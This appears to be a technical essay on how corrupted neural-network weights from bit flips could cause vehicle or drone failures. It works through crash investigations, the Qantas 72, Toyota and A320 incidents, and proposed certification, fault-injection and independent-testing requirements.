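A crash may cut the power to a car's computer, or rescuers may disconnect the battery. DRAM then loses its contents, usually within seconds or minutes. When the computer restarts, it loads clean weights from storage and passes its self-tests. A later software update can also overwrite the stored weights.

Ordinary logs record error codes, software versions and perhaps the objects the network detected, but not the contents of memory. The version number stays the same even if a weight in memory has changed.

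Suspect parts often don't reach anyone who could examine them. Between 2003 and 2008, Qantas recorded 116 other fault events with the same type of navigation unit on its A330s. It removed the unit after 24 of them, and the manufacturer confirmed a lasting fault in 12. The ATSB reports that the manufacturer knew about problems only when an airline sent it the unit.

A recorder could preserve the evidence without saving the whole memory. OpenPilot's main network would fill about 5,700 blocks of 4 KB, and a list of their reference hashes would take up 180 KB. When the crash sensor triggers, the computer could hash each block and save only the blocks whose hashes don't match the list. As with the run-time hash, this would take tens of milliseconds, so the backup power supply would not have to last long.

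Public evidence on weapons is lacking, so we have to rely on inference. A missile that explodes leaves no memory to examine, but a test missile could transmit a hash of its neural network's weights with its other telemetry. Sending a 32-byte hash once a second would add only 256 bits a second.

### Working through an investigation

Suppose a car fails to brake at a crossing and hits a pedestrian. Its recorder has saved ten seconds of raw pictures (300 frames), the network's outputs for each frame, and one block of weights that differed from the signed file. The outputs contain no pedestrian. The investigator would proceed as follows.

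1. Keep the computer off the network so that no update can reach it. Copy the recorder's contents and hash the copy, so that others can confirm nobody has altered it.
2. Compare the recovered block with the signed file. One 8-bit weight has changed from 0.05 to −1.23, the sign-bit flip in the earlier example.
3. Run the 300 frames through the network with clean weights, on a healthy computer of the same type with the same software.
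4. Run them again on that computer with the recovered weights.
5. Compare both sets of outputs with those the car recorded.

| With clean weights | With recovered weights | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the pedestrian | Misses the pedestrian, with the same outputs as the car | The wrong weight caused the miss |
| Misses the pedestrian | Misses the pedestrian | A healthy network would have failed too, because of a limit of the model or an error in the released file |
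| Finds the pedestrian | Finds the pedestrian | The cause was elsewhere, such as faulty arithmetic or a wrong weight in a buffer that nobody saved |
| Misses the pedestrian | Finds the pedestrian | A healthy network would have failed, and the bit probably flipped afterwards |

The outputs need to match exactly because the crash itself could have flipped the bit, for example by disturbing the power supply. If the outputs from before the impact match the second replay bit for bit and differ from the first, the weight was already wrong before the crash. Frames saved earlier in the trip can narrow down when the weight changed.

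If nobody recovered the weights, the clean replay can still show that something in the car differed from a healthy computer. The investigator could then search for a bit flip that reproduces the recorded outputs. Trying all 186 million single-bit flips in OpenPilot's main network on one frame, at 0.2 seconds each, would take one machine about 430 days, or 100 machines just over four days. An exact match, confirmed on the other frames, would be strong evidence that this flip had occurred.

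Even if a wrong weight made the network miss the pedestrian, it may not have caused the collision. If the clean network first detects the pedestrian half a second before impact, a car travelling at 35 mph is only 8 metres away and would have hit them anyway. A closed-loop simulation with the clean weights can test whether the car would have avoided the collision.

The replays also don't show why the bit flipped. The investigator can test the memory cell, look for corrected errors at nearby addresses and check who had access to the computer. A neutron leaves no trace, so the investigator can only infer one by ruling out other causes. Investigators faced the same difficulty in the next three cases, none of which involved a neural network.

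### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply measurements such as speed and altitude, began sending brief false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The ATSB worked out how the false values caused the dive. After a sudden jump in the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the flight control computers used the previous value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next value as valid. A second false value was present at that moment, so the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall. Airbus confirmed in simulations that false values of the recorded size could produce the elevator movements.

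Investigators could not reconstruct what had happened inside the unit. It had not stored the expected fault messages. It worked normally after being switched off and on again, and it passed extensive tests. The false angles were within the permitted range, so a range check would not have caught them. The unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but the ATSB never established what triggered this.

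The ATSB rated a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault and the physical environment as very unlikely triggers, and interference from other aircraft systems as unlikely. It found "insufficient evidence to estimate likelihood" for a particle strike. The neutron flux was normal that day, at about 1,000 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour. An expert advised testing the affected units in a neutron beam with a broad range of energies. The manufacturers did not think the test worthwhile, partly because more common failures might have hidden the rare one, and it was never done.

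The failure had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and investigators found from the serial numbers that two of the three were on the same unit. With more than 8,000 units in service, the chance of this happening at random is about 1 in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that a slight hardware weakness in a few units was probably involved.

ATSB used the words "extremely unlikely" only for two particles hitting the same transistor in one unit, but SIDC states that ATSB considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. In the Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Clive Dyer, who advised the investigation, overstates the evidence for a bit flip. He speaks of the unexplained cause of "the bit flip", although investigators had not established that there was one.

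Airbus redesigned the flight control software to handle such false values whatever their source, so it did not need to know the trigger to prevent a repeat. Similarly, a developer can prove that a car tolerates a particular wrong model weight without knowing what might cause the error.

### Toyota's unintended acceleration

From 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither problem seemed to explain, so NHTSA asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. In its 2011 report, NASA found none that could explain the reports of large, uncontrolled throttle openings. It added that this did not rule out the electronics, because the system was too complex to test completely.

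In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, killing the passenger and injuring the driver. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that corrupted memory could stop a software task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. In tests on a car, flipping a bit had stopped the task, and the safeguards had not always responded. Barr also testified that the main processor's memory had no ECC, although NASA had believed it did.

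The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Because the trial was civil, the plaintiffs had to show only that their account was more likely true than not.

NASA's finding and Barr's theory are compatible. Fault injection showed that a bit flip could have this effect, but nobody had a record of the Camry's memory that could show one had occurred. NASA's conclusion also depended on what it knew about the design, and an error about ECC could have led its engineers to underestimate the risk from memory corruption.

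In many other cases, crash recorder data suggested that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. In 2010, NHTSA read the recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration, and most showed no braking. But a recorder stores data from the car's electronics, so a fault in the electronics can affect the record too.

### The Airbus A320 pitch-down

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that reproduces US accident records. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to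 another.

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's report, which states that flight recorder data pointed to the second ELAC. Mechanics replaced it, and the system then passed its test. Investigators later examined the ELACs at Thales, their manufacturer.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". About 6,000 aircraft needed a change, which for the affected ELACs was a return from software version L104 to L103+. According to SIDC, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change by 1 December.

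Radiation specialists soon questioned the solar explanation. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, point out that radiation at that altitude was normal on the day, with no solar event of concern. The storm that raised it almost tenfold came two weeks later. Ryden and Dyer do not rule out a particle strike, since normal radiation can also flip bits. SIDC considers a cosmic ray more plausible than a solar particle.

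SIDC reports that Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a bit flip caused by radiation. This is weaker evidence than finding the flipped bit, because the real cause may not have been among the scenarios tested. The ATSB also ruled out most of the alternatives in the Qantas case, but did not treat this as proof of a particle strike.

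Later findings have not settled the matter. Daniels noted in May 2026 that Airbus had released no further information, so outsiders could only guess. He guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and that the software did not protect well enough. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It allows suitable later ELAC versions as well as L103+. The narrative reproduced by NTSB Reports refers to a concern with the software's design and describes the investigation as ongoing.

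Going back to L103+ was a reasonable precaution, regardless of whether a bit flipped or what flipped it. But it would take a long time without a second event to show that it worked. If L104 flew *T* hours before its one known event, then by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 3*T* hours without an event to show, at 95% confidence, that the new rate is below one event per *T* hours.

### What crash reports and recorders contain

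Investigators of crashes involving automated vehicles have several official sources of data, but a silent bit flip leaves little direct evidence in any of them.

| Source | What it contains | What a flipped weight would leave |
|---|---|---|
| US crash reports to NHTSA | Place, conditions, speed, injuries, software version and a description | The crash, with the normal software version |
| US event data recorders | Speed, accelerator and brake use, and the force of the crash | The car's movements |
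| Recorders under UN Regulation 157 | When the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, made an emergency manoeuvre or detected a severe failure | No failure entry, because nothing detected one |
| Aircraft flight data recorders | Measurements such as altitude and control positions | The aircraft's movements |

The US reports come under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The version that took effect in June 2025 covers specified crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Event data recorders have traditionally kept five seconds of data from before a crash. A 2024 rule extends this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for future vehicles. Longer recordings would help reconstruct the car's movements, but an investigator would still need the camera images and model weights for a replay.

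Developers' own logs often contain much more. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators used the car's data to trace how its software repeatedly reclassified her, from an unknown object to a vehicle to a bicycle. They also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, which explained the behaviour without a hardware fault. A corrupted weight could produce similar changes in classification, and investigators could not tell the two causes apart from a log of the classifications alone.

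No public investigation appears to have traced an accident involving an AI system to corrupted parameters. Such accidents may be very rare. At the higher radiation rate in the fleet example, about 35 flips a year remain after ECC across 100,000 cars. If one in 100 of those were harmful, the fleet would have one about every three years, and not all of them would cause a crash. But if such a crash has happened, an investigator with only the official records would probably have attributed it to an ordinary mistake by the network or the driver.

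## What certification and testing would need to cover

Inspectors normally test a car whose neural network weights are intact, and crash recorders seldom save the weights. To be adequate, certification would therefore need to require developers to provide evidence about corrupted weights before approval, and vehicles to record enough data in service to check that evidence. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and concludes that current standards do not fully cover the networks' limitations.

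The ten requirements below, including their pass criteria, are proposals. Current rules contain parts of most of them, but no authority has adopted the whole set.

| Requirement | Evidence to submit | Possible pass criterion | Do current rules require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared fault model | Every cause considered, with its rate and duration, including multi-bit, permanent and arithmetic faults | Developers test each cause or give a reason for excluding it, and measure rates on the actual chip | Partly. ISO 26262 requires hardware failure rates but does not treat weights separately |
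| Random and searched fault injection | Results from the vehicle's own type of computer, with the search method and the time spent on it | The 95% upper bound on harmful faults fits the failure budget, and a tested protection stops every fault the search finds | Partly. ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, but no rule specifies model weights |
| Accuracy limits under fault | Lost and false objects by class and operating condition | A fault counts as harmful if it loses more than 2% of any class in any condition, or causes unwanted braking | No |
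| Parameter integrity | A list of every copy of the weights, with hash checks from release to run time | A change to any copy raises an alarm | Partly. UN Regulation 156 and DO-178C cover the stored file |
| Measured diagnostic coverage | Detection rates for harmful faults, by fault type | At least 99%, at 95% confidence | Partly. ISO 26262 sets a similar target for ASIL D but accepts estimates |
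| Detection time | Longest time to detect and respond, and shortest time to a hazard | The response finishes before the earliest hazard, with a stated margin | Yes in principle, in ISO 26262 |
| Independent channels | The source of each channel's weights, and tests with the same fault in both | No single corrupted copy reaches both channels | Yes in principle, in ISO 26262 |
| Joint safety and security analysis | One list of critical faults that both teams use | Each fault has a protection against accident and against attack | Partly. ISO 26262 requires the teams to communicate, not to share an analysis |
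| Retesting after changes | New results for each model, compiler or chip | The evidence matches the released version exactly | Partly. UN Regulation 156 requires an assessment of each update |
| Logging and reporting | Corrected errors with addresses, failed checks, and altered weights after a crash | An investigator can replay a recorded failure | Partly. The new UN rules require monitoring but not these records |

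### Making the requirements testable

Flipping only single bits in stored weights tests the easiest part of the fault model. *TreeFI* limits itself to single-bit flips because modelling multi-bit errors would require detailed data on the hardware. That is reasonable in research on sampling, but approval requires that hardware data. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) found that the type and location of a permanent fault both affect the probability of a wrong classification, so one "stuck bit" test cannot represent all permanent faults. The tests should also include the circuits that process results after the multipliers. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) simulates both these circuits and the multiplier grid, and notes that earlier studies often looked only at the grid's output.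 It describes radiation tests as the most realistic method but a poor way to see how faults spread, which is a good reason to require simulation as well.

The earlier 3/*n* rule keeps the number of test objects manageable even with separate accuracy limits for each class and condition. If a faulty network still finds all of 150 pedestrians that the healthy network found at night, the tester can be 95% confident that the fault loses fewer than 2% of the pedestrians the healthy network would find at night. Six classes in five conditions would need 4,500 such objects. With one object per image and 0.2 seconds per image, each fault would take 15 minutes to test, and 9,604 faults would take one machine 100 days or 100 machines one day.

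The same rule applies to diagnostic coverage. If the protections catch all 300 harmful faults in a test, the tester can claim coverage above 99% with 95% confidence. If they miss one, the same claim requires about 475 harmful faults. The faults have to be drawn at random, and only those that prove harmful count, so if one bit flip in 1,000 does harm, finding 300 takes about 300,000 injections.

A new compiler can invalidate earlier test results even when the network's accuracy stays the same. Compilers often multiply the scale factors from batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights. This barely changes the network's outputs, but it changes the stored weights and therefore which bits are critical.

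Manufacturers have resisted logging. In its 2024 rulemaking, NHTSA considered requiring emergency-braking systems to store data. Volkswagen objected that judging an activation usually requires camera images, which most current vehicles could not store. The NTSB, which investigates US accidents, replied that without data it would be very hard to tell whether the systems had been active in a crash. NHTSA left the requirement out. At the image size used earlier, ten seconds of images from one camera take up only 540 MB, but an older computer may be unable to write them fast enough. The crash sensor should also trigger the recording, because a system that fails to detect a pedestrian does not activate.

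*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a run-time monitor whose audit logs connect each alarm to a formal rule and a safety goal. These logs would make alarms easier to trace, but they would omit any output that breaks no written rule.

### An invented emergency-braking camera

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Assurance 2.0, an approach in which developers explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. The following example is a search for defeaters in a safety case that appears sound.

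Suppose that a car's camera network has 6 million 8-bit weights, or 48 megabits. At start-up, the computer copies them from main memory, which has ECC, to the accelerator's on-chip memory, which does not. They stay there until the driver switches the car off. The chip supplier's beam tests give 500 FIT per megabit, so the raw rate is 24,000 FIT. The manufacturer has set a limit of 10 FIT for faults that cause a missed pedestrian or unwanted hard braking. (It could have rated the missed pedestrian QM because the driver is responsible for braking, and then no hardware limit would apply.) It injected 9,604 random flips, found none critical, and claims an upper bound of

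24,000 × 3 / 9,604 ≈ 7.5 FIT.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer submits | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fault model | Single bit flips in memory | It omits multi-bit errors and faulty multipliers |
| Fault injection | 9,604 random flips in 32-bit weights on a workstation | The car uses 8-bit weights, and nobody searched for critical bits |
| Accuracy limits | Average precision never fell by more than one point | The score does not show which objects the network lost |
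| Parameter integrity | A signed file, hashed at start-up | Nothing checks the on-chip copy during the drive |
| Diagnostic coverage | 99.9%, from the memory supplier | The figure covers main memory only |
| Detection time | A self-test every 10 seconds and a warning lamp within 15 | This is too slow for unwanted braking |
| Independent channels | Radar confirms the camera's detections | The radar software checks only objects that the camera has reported |
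| Joint analysis | Separate safety and security reports | A workshop tool can write to the on-chip memory, and neither report mentions it |
| Retesting | Results for version 1.0 of the network | The car ships with version 1.3 |
| Logging | A count of corrected errors | It gives no addresses and omits the on-chip memory |

Finding zero critical faults should have worried the assessor. About 300 of the 9,604 flips must have hit the top exponent bit, where flips cause most of the harm in floating-point networks. If none of them did damage, either the measure of harm was too lenient or the injection tool was not working.

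Suppose the manufacturer repeats the test on the car's own computer with the proposed accuracy limits, and 12 of 9,604 flips each cause the system to lose more than 2% of pedestrians in the dark. The estimated rate of harmful faults is then 30 FIT, with an upper bound of 49 FIT, so the system misses its target by a wide margin.

A car with a silent hardware fault may also have passed every track test. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets US tests that include pedestrian runs in darkness but exclude any car whose malfunction lamp is on. NHTSA rejected requests to pass cars that succeeded in five runs out of seven, saying this would tolerate failures under ideal conditions. Requiring success on a single run is strict for a car that works properly, but it would seldom expose a corrupted network. If a wrong weight made the network miss one pedestrian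 in ten, the car would still pass a single run 90% of the time and seven runs in a row about half the time.

Standard 127 requires the system to "continuously detect system malfunctions" and alert the driver. On a literal reading, this includes a wrong weight in the neural network that would make the car fail the pedestrian test. But in 2024 NHTSA declined to specify which failures it would test. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed procedures to verify that a car detects a malfunction and warns the driver. According to *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), from the Russian motoring site 110km.ru, the warning lamp would have to light within 15 seconds of start-up or of a fault that occurs while driving.

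Whether 15 seconds is fast enough depends on the hazard. A network that fails to detect pedestrians does harm only if somebody steps into the road while the weight is wrong. In a one-hour drive, an undetected flip lasts half an hour on average. Detecting it within 15 seconds and reloading the weights would cut that exposure by more than 99%. Lighting the lamp alone would not achieve this, because the car would still lack working pedestrian detection.

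Unwanted braking can start as soon as the network detects an object that is not there. Steering faults can also act quickly. In one run with the newer version of OpenPilot, Zhao and colleagues recorded a lane departure 0.79 seconds after the fault. A 15-second limit is too long to protect against such hazards.

The cheapest repair may be to reload the weights from main memory for every frame. At 30 frames a second, this would use 180 MB/s of memory bandwidth. A bit flip in the on-chip copy would then last at most one frame, and the software could ignore an object that appears in only one frame. ECC would protect the copy in main memory. The manufacturer would still have to test the arithmetic, close the workshop tool's access and give the radar an independent role.

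Closed-loop testing of the repaired system, with 500 runs covering six fault types, would take only about a week on one test rig. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate 12 minutes per run and 12 hours to prepare each fault type by hand, which gives a total of 172 hours.

### What changes for a military drone

No public source describes a test of this kind on a military drone, so this example is an inference from the civil evidence. A surveillance drone might use the same chip and a network of the same size to find vehicles on the ground, staying at 6,000 metres for 30 hours. At 70 times the sea-level neutron flux, its on-chip memory would have a bit flip about every 600 hours, or in about one flight out of 20. Reloading the weights for every frame would limit the effect of each flip to one frame, as it does in the car.

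The accuracy limits would need to change more. If the drone selects targets, the worst error may be labelling a civilian vehicle as military. To show that a fault causes this error in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester would need to run 30,000 images of civilian vehicles without seeing it once. This test takes 100 minutes per fault, so it is practical only for faults that have passed a shorter test.

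A drone has nobody on board to see a warning lamp, and an alarm sent to a remote operator may arrive late or not at all. The applicant should therefore show what the onboard software does after an alarm in each phase of the mission, including when the drone has lost its radio link. The fault model should include faults caused by electromagnetic attack and by years in storage. The security analysis should assume that the enemy has captured a drone and read its model weights. This makes the search for critical faults more important than it is for a car, and it means that logs need to be encrypted.

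### Do hardware metrics and ECC suffice?

ISO/PAS 8800 covers random hardware errors in AI elements, but it requires developers to meet ISO 26262 to argue that the risk from these errors is reasonable, and the metrics in ISO 26262 treat weights like any other data. A good argument for relying on those metrics is that an engineer can assume every bit flip that escapes ECC is critical, and so avoid testing the network. If the invented car had on-chip ECC that handled 99.99% of flips, the engineer could show without fault injection that the remaining 2.4 FIT was well under the limit, and the result would stay valid when the network changed.

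For accidental bit flips in memory, that argument is sound if ECC covers every copy of the weights and beam tests support the 99.99% figure. ECC cannot detect wrong values that come from a faulty multiplier, a workshop tool or a corrupted release, so the argument does not cover those. ECC on every copy could therefore replace much of the fault injection into weights, but the integrity checks, arithmetic tests and security analysis would still be needed.

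Another difficulty is that the work is divided between two standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* assigns sensor faults to ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 by their root cause, but acknowledges that some, such as poor calibration caused by ageing, could fall under either. Since a weight corrupted by a bit flip can look like an ordinary weakness of the model, engineers may follow ISO 21448 and never check the hardware. The planned revision of ISO/PAS 8800 would be a good place to require that check. ISO says the current edition does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

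### Should approval rest on average or worst-case faults?

*TreeFI* points out that estimating failure rates and searching for critical bits answer different questions. It aims to estimate the rate with fewer injections, and needed 11.2 times fewer on average in its tests on weights. Those tests used 32-bit floating-point numbers, where the damage from a flip depends heavily on the original value. In an 8-bit integer, flipping a given bit always changes the value by the same amount, so the method would probably save far fewer injections on the invented car.

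Zhao and colleagues argue that conventional fault injection is too limited and that safety assessments should consider both which bits flip and when. A defective processor tends to corrupt the same bit positions repeatedly, so one car could keep suffering the same critical error while the fleet's average error rate stayed low. An average would also understate the risk from an attacker, who would choose the most damaging bit.

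A rule that rejected any network with a critical fault would reject nearly all large networks. It would also reward applicants for searching poorly, because they would find fewer critical faults.

Mathematical proof avoids that problem, though so far only for small networks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, treat an attacked weight as an unknown that could take any value a permitted flip might give it. Their tool, BFAVerifier, calculates limits on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. If those limits are too loose to prove that the answer stays the same, it gives a standard solver an exact optimisation problem instead. For most of the healthy networks they tested, they proved that no permitted flip would change the answer.

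The tests covered one to four flipped bits and networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons. Some were for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, so the method may already suit small networks that advise a drone on manoeuvres. It is far from ready for a camera network with millions of weights. Each proof applies only to the chosen input region, and Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who can write directly to memory.

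A workable compromise is to inject faults at random to decide whether accidental faults fit the failure budget, and to search for critical faults to test the protections. The applicant would then re-inject each critical fault found with the protections on and show that they stop it. Someone other than the applicant should do the searching, or the rules should set a minimum computing time for it.

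### Are ordinary perception errors more urgent?

An engineer could reasonably ask why money should go to flipped bits first, when systems make many mistakes even when their hardware is working properly. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, emergency braking performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA has proposed moving the main deadline for its braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports complaints from truck drivers about braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that NHTSA, when it adopted the standard, estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year.

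A rough calculation supports the objection. We assume that each of the 100,000 cars in the earlier fleet needs emergency braking once in ten years, and that a healthy network misses one emergency in 100. For random flips, we use the higher radiation rate and assume that one flip in 100 makes the network miss every emergency until the end of the drive.

| Cause | Missed emergencies across the fleet |
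|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 100 a year |
| Random flips, without ECC | 1 in about 20 years |
| Random flips, with ECC | 1 in about 20,000 years |
| A release file corrupted after testing, which makes every car miss one emergency in ten | 83 a month |

On these assumptions, better performance in the dark would prevent far more harm than any protection against random bit flips. Unwanted braking slightly strengthens the case for protection, because it can happen without an emergency. If every harmful flip caused unwanted braking, the fleet would have about 350 cases a year without ECC and one every three years with it.

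The last row shows the best reason to act, because a single corrupted file could cause almost as many missed emergencies in a month as ordinary errors do in a year, and a hash check needs very few resources. A sensible order for driver assistance would therefore be to protect the release file and the copies in memory, then log any mismatches, then confirm what ECC covers. The full set of fault-injection tests is easier to justify for driverless vehicles and weapons, where nobody can correct a mistake.

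### Who could test independently?

Carmakers disagree about whether regulators should require safety records as well as vehicle tests. In the 2024 rulemaking, NHTSA asked whether manufacturers should keep records showing that they had followed standards such as ISO 26262 to prevent false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported the idea. The carmaker FCA said a safety standard should judge only the vehicle presented at the test site. NHTSA chose track tests, but said it could still demand such records in an investigation. In June 2026, it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

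FCA's approach cannot work for corrupted weights, because the security that stops attackers from writing to a car's memory also stops an outside tester from creating the fault. The manufacturer would have to supply a test computer with the same chip and software but with that protection switched off. Yuan and Kurdahi put the cost of their test hardware below $5,000, so equipment is not the main obstacle.

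Manufacturers have good reasons to keep their weights secret, but an assessor can check a random injection campaign without receiving a copy. One possible procedure has four steps:

1. The developer freezes the compiled model and sends the assessor its hash.
2. The assessor replies with a random number, which a published program turns into a list of bits to flip.
3. The developer runs the tests on its own premises and returns only the outcome for each fault.
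4. The assessor visits, checks the hash, repeats some of the tests and runs others with new images.

If the developer had falsified 1% of the outcomes, repeating 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The developer must send the hash before seeing the list, so it cannot then choose a more favourable version.

A search for critical faults is harder to arrange because it needs access to the model's weights. A specialist team could do this on the developer's premises, provided the developer did not control the team's budget or report. Chip makers' secrecy is less of an obstacle. A laboratory can buy commercial modules and measure their bit-flip rates in a particle beam without the supplier's help, although it cannot do this for chips made only for the military.

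For weapons, assessors with security clearance could come from another armed service or an allied government. The programme would keep the locations of critical bits secret and release only the number of faults tested, their types and how many did harm. Those totals are of little use to an enemy who does not know which bits to flip. An ally buying the weapon could itself supply the random number, so that the seller could not prepare the result in advance.
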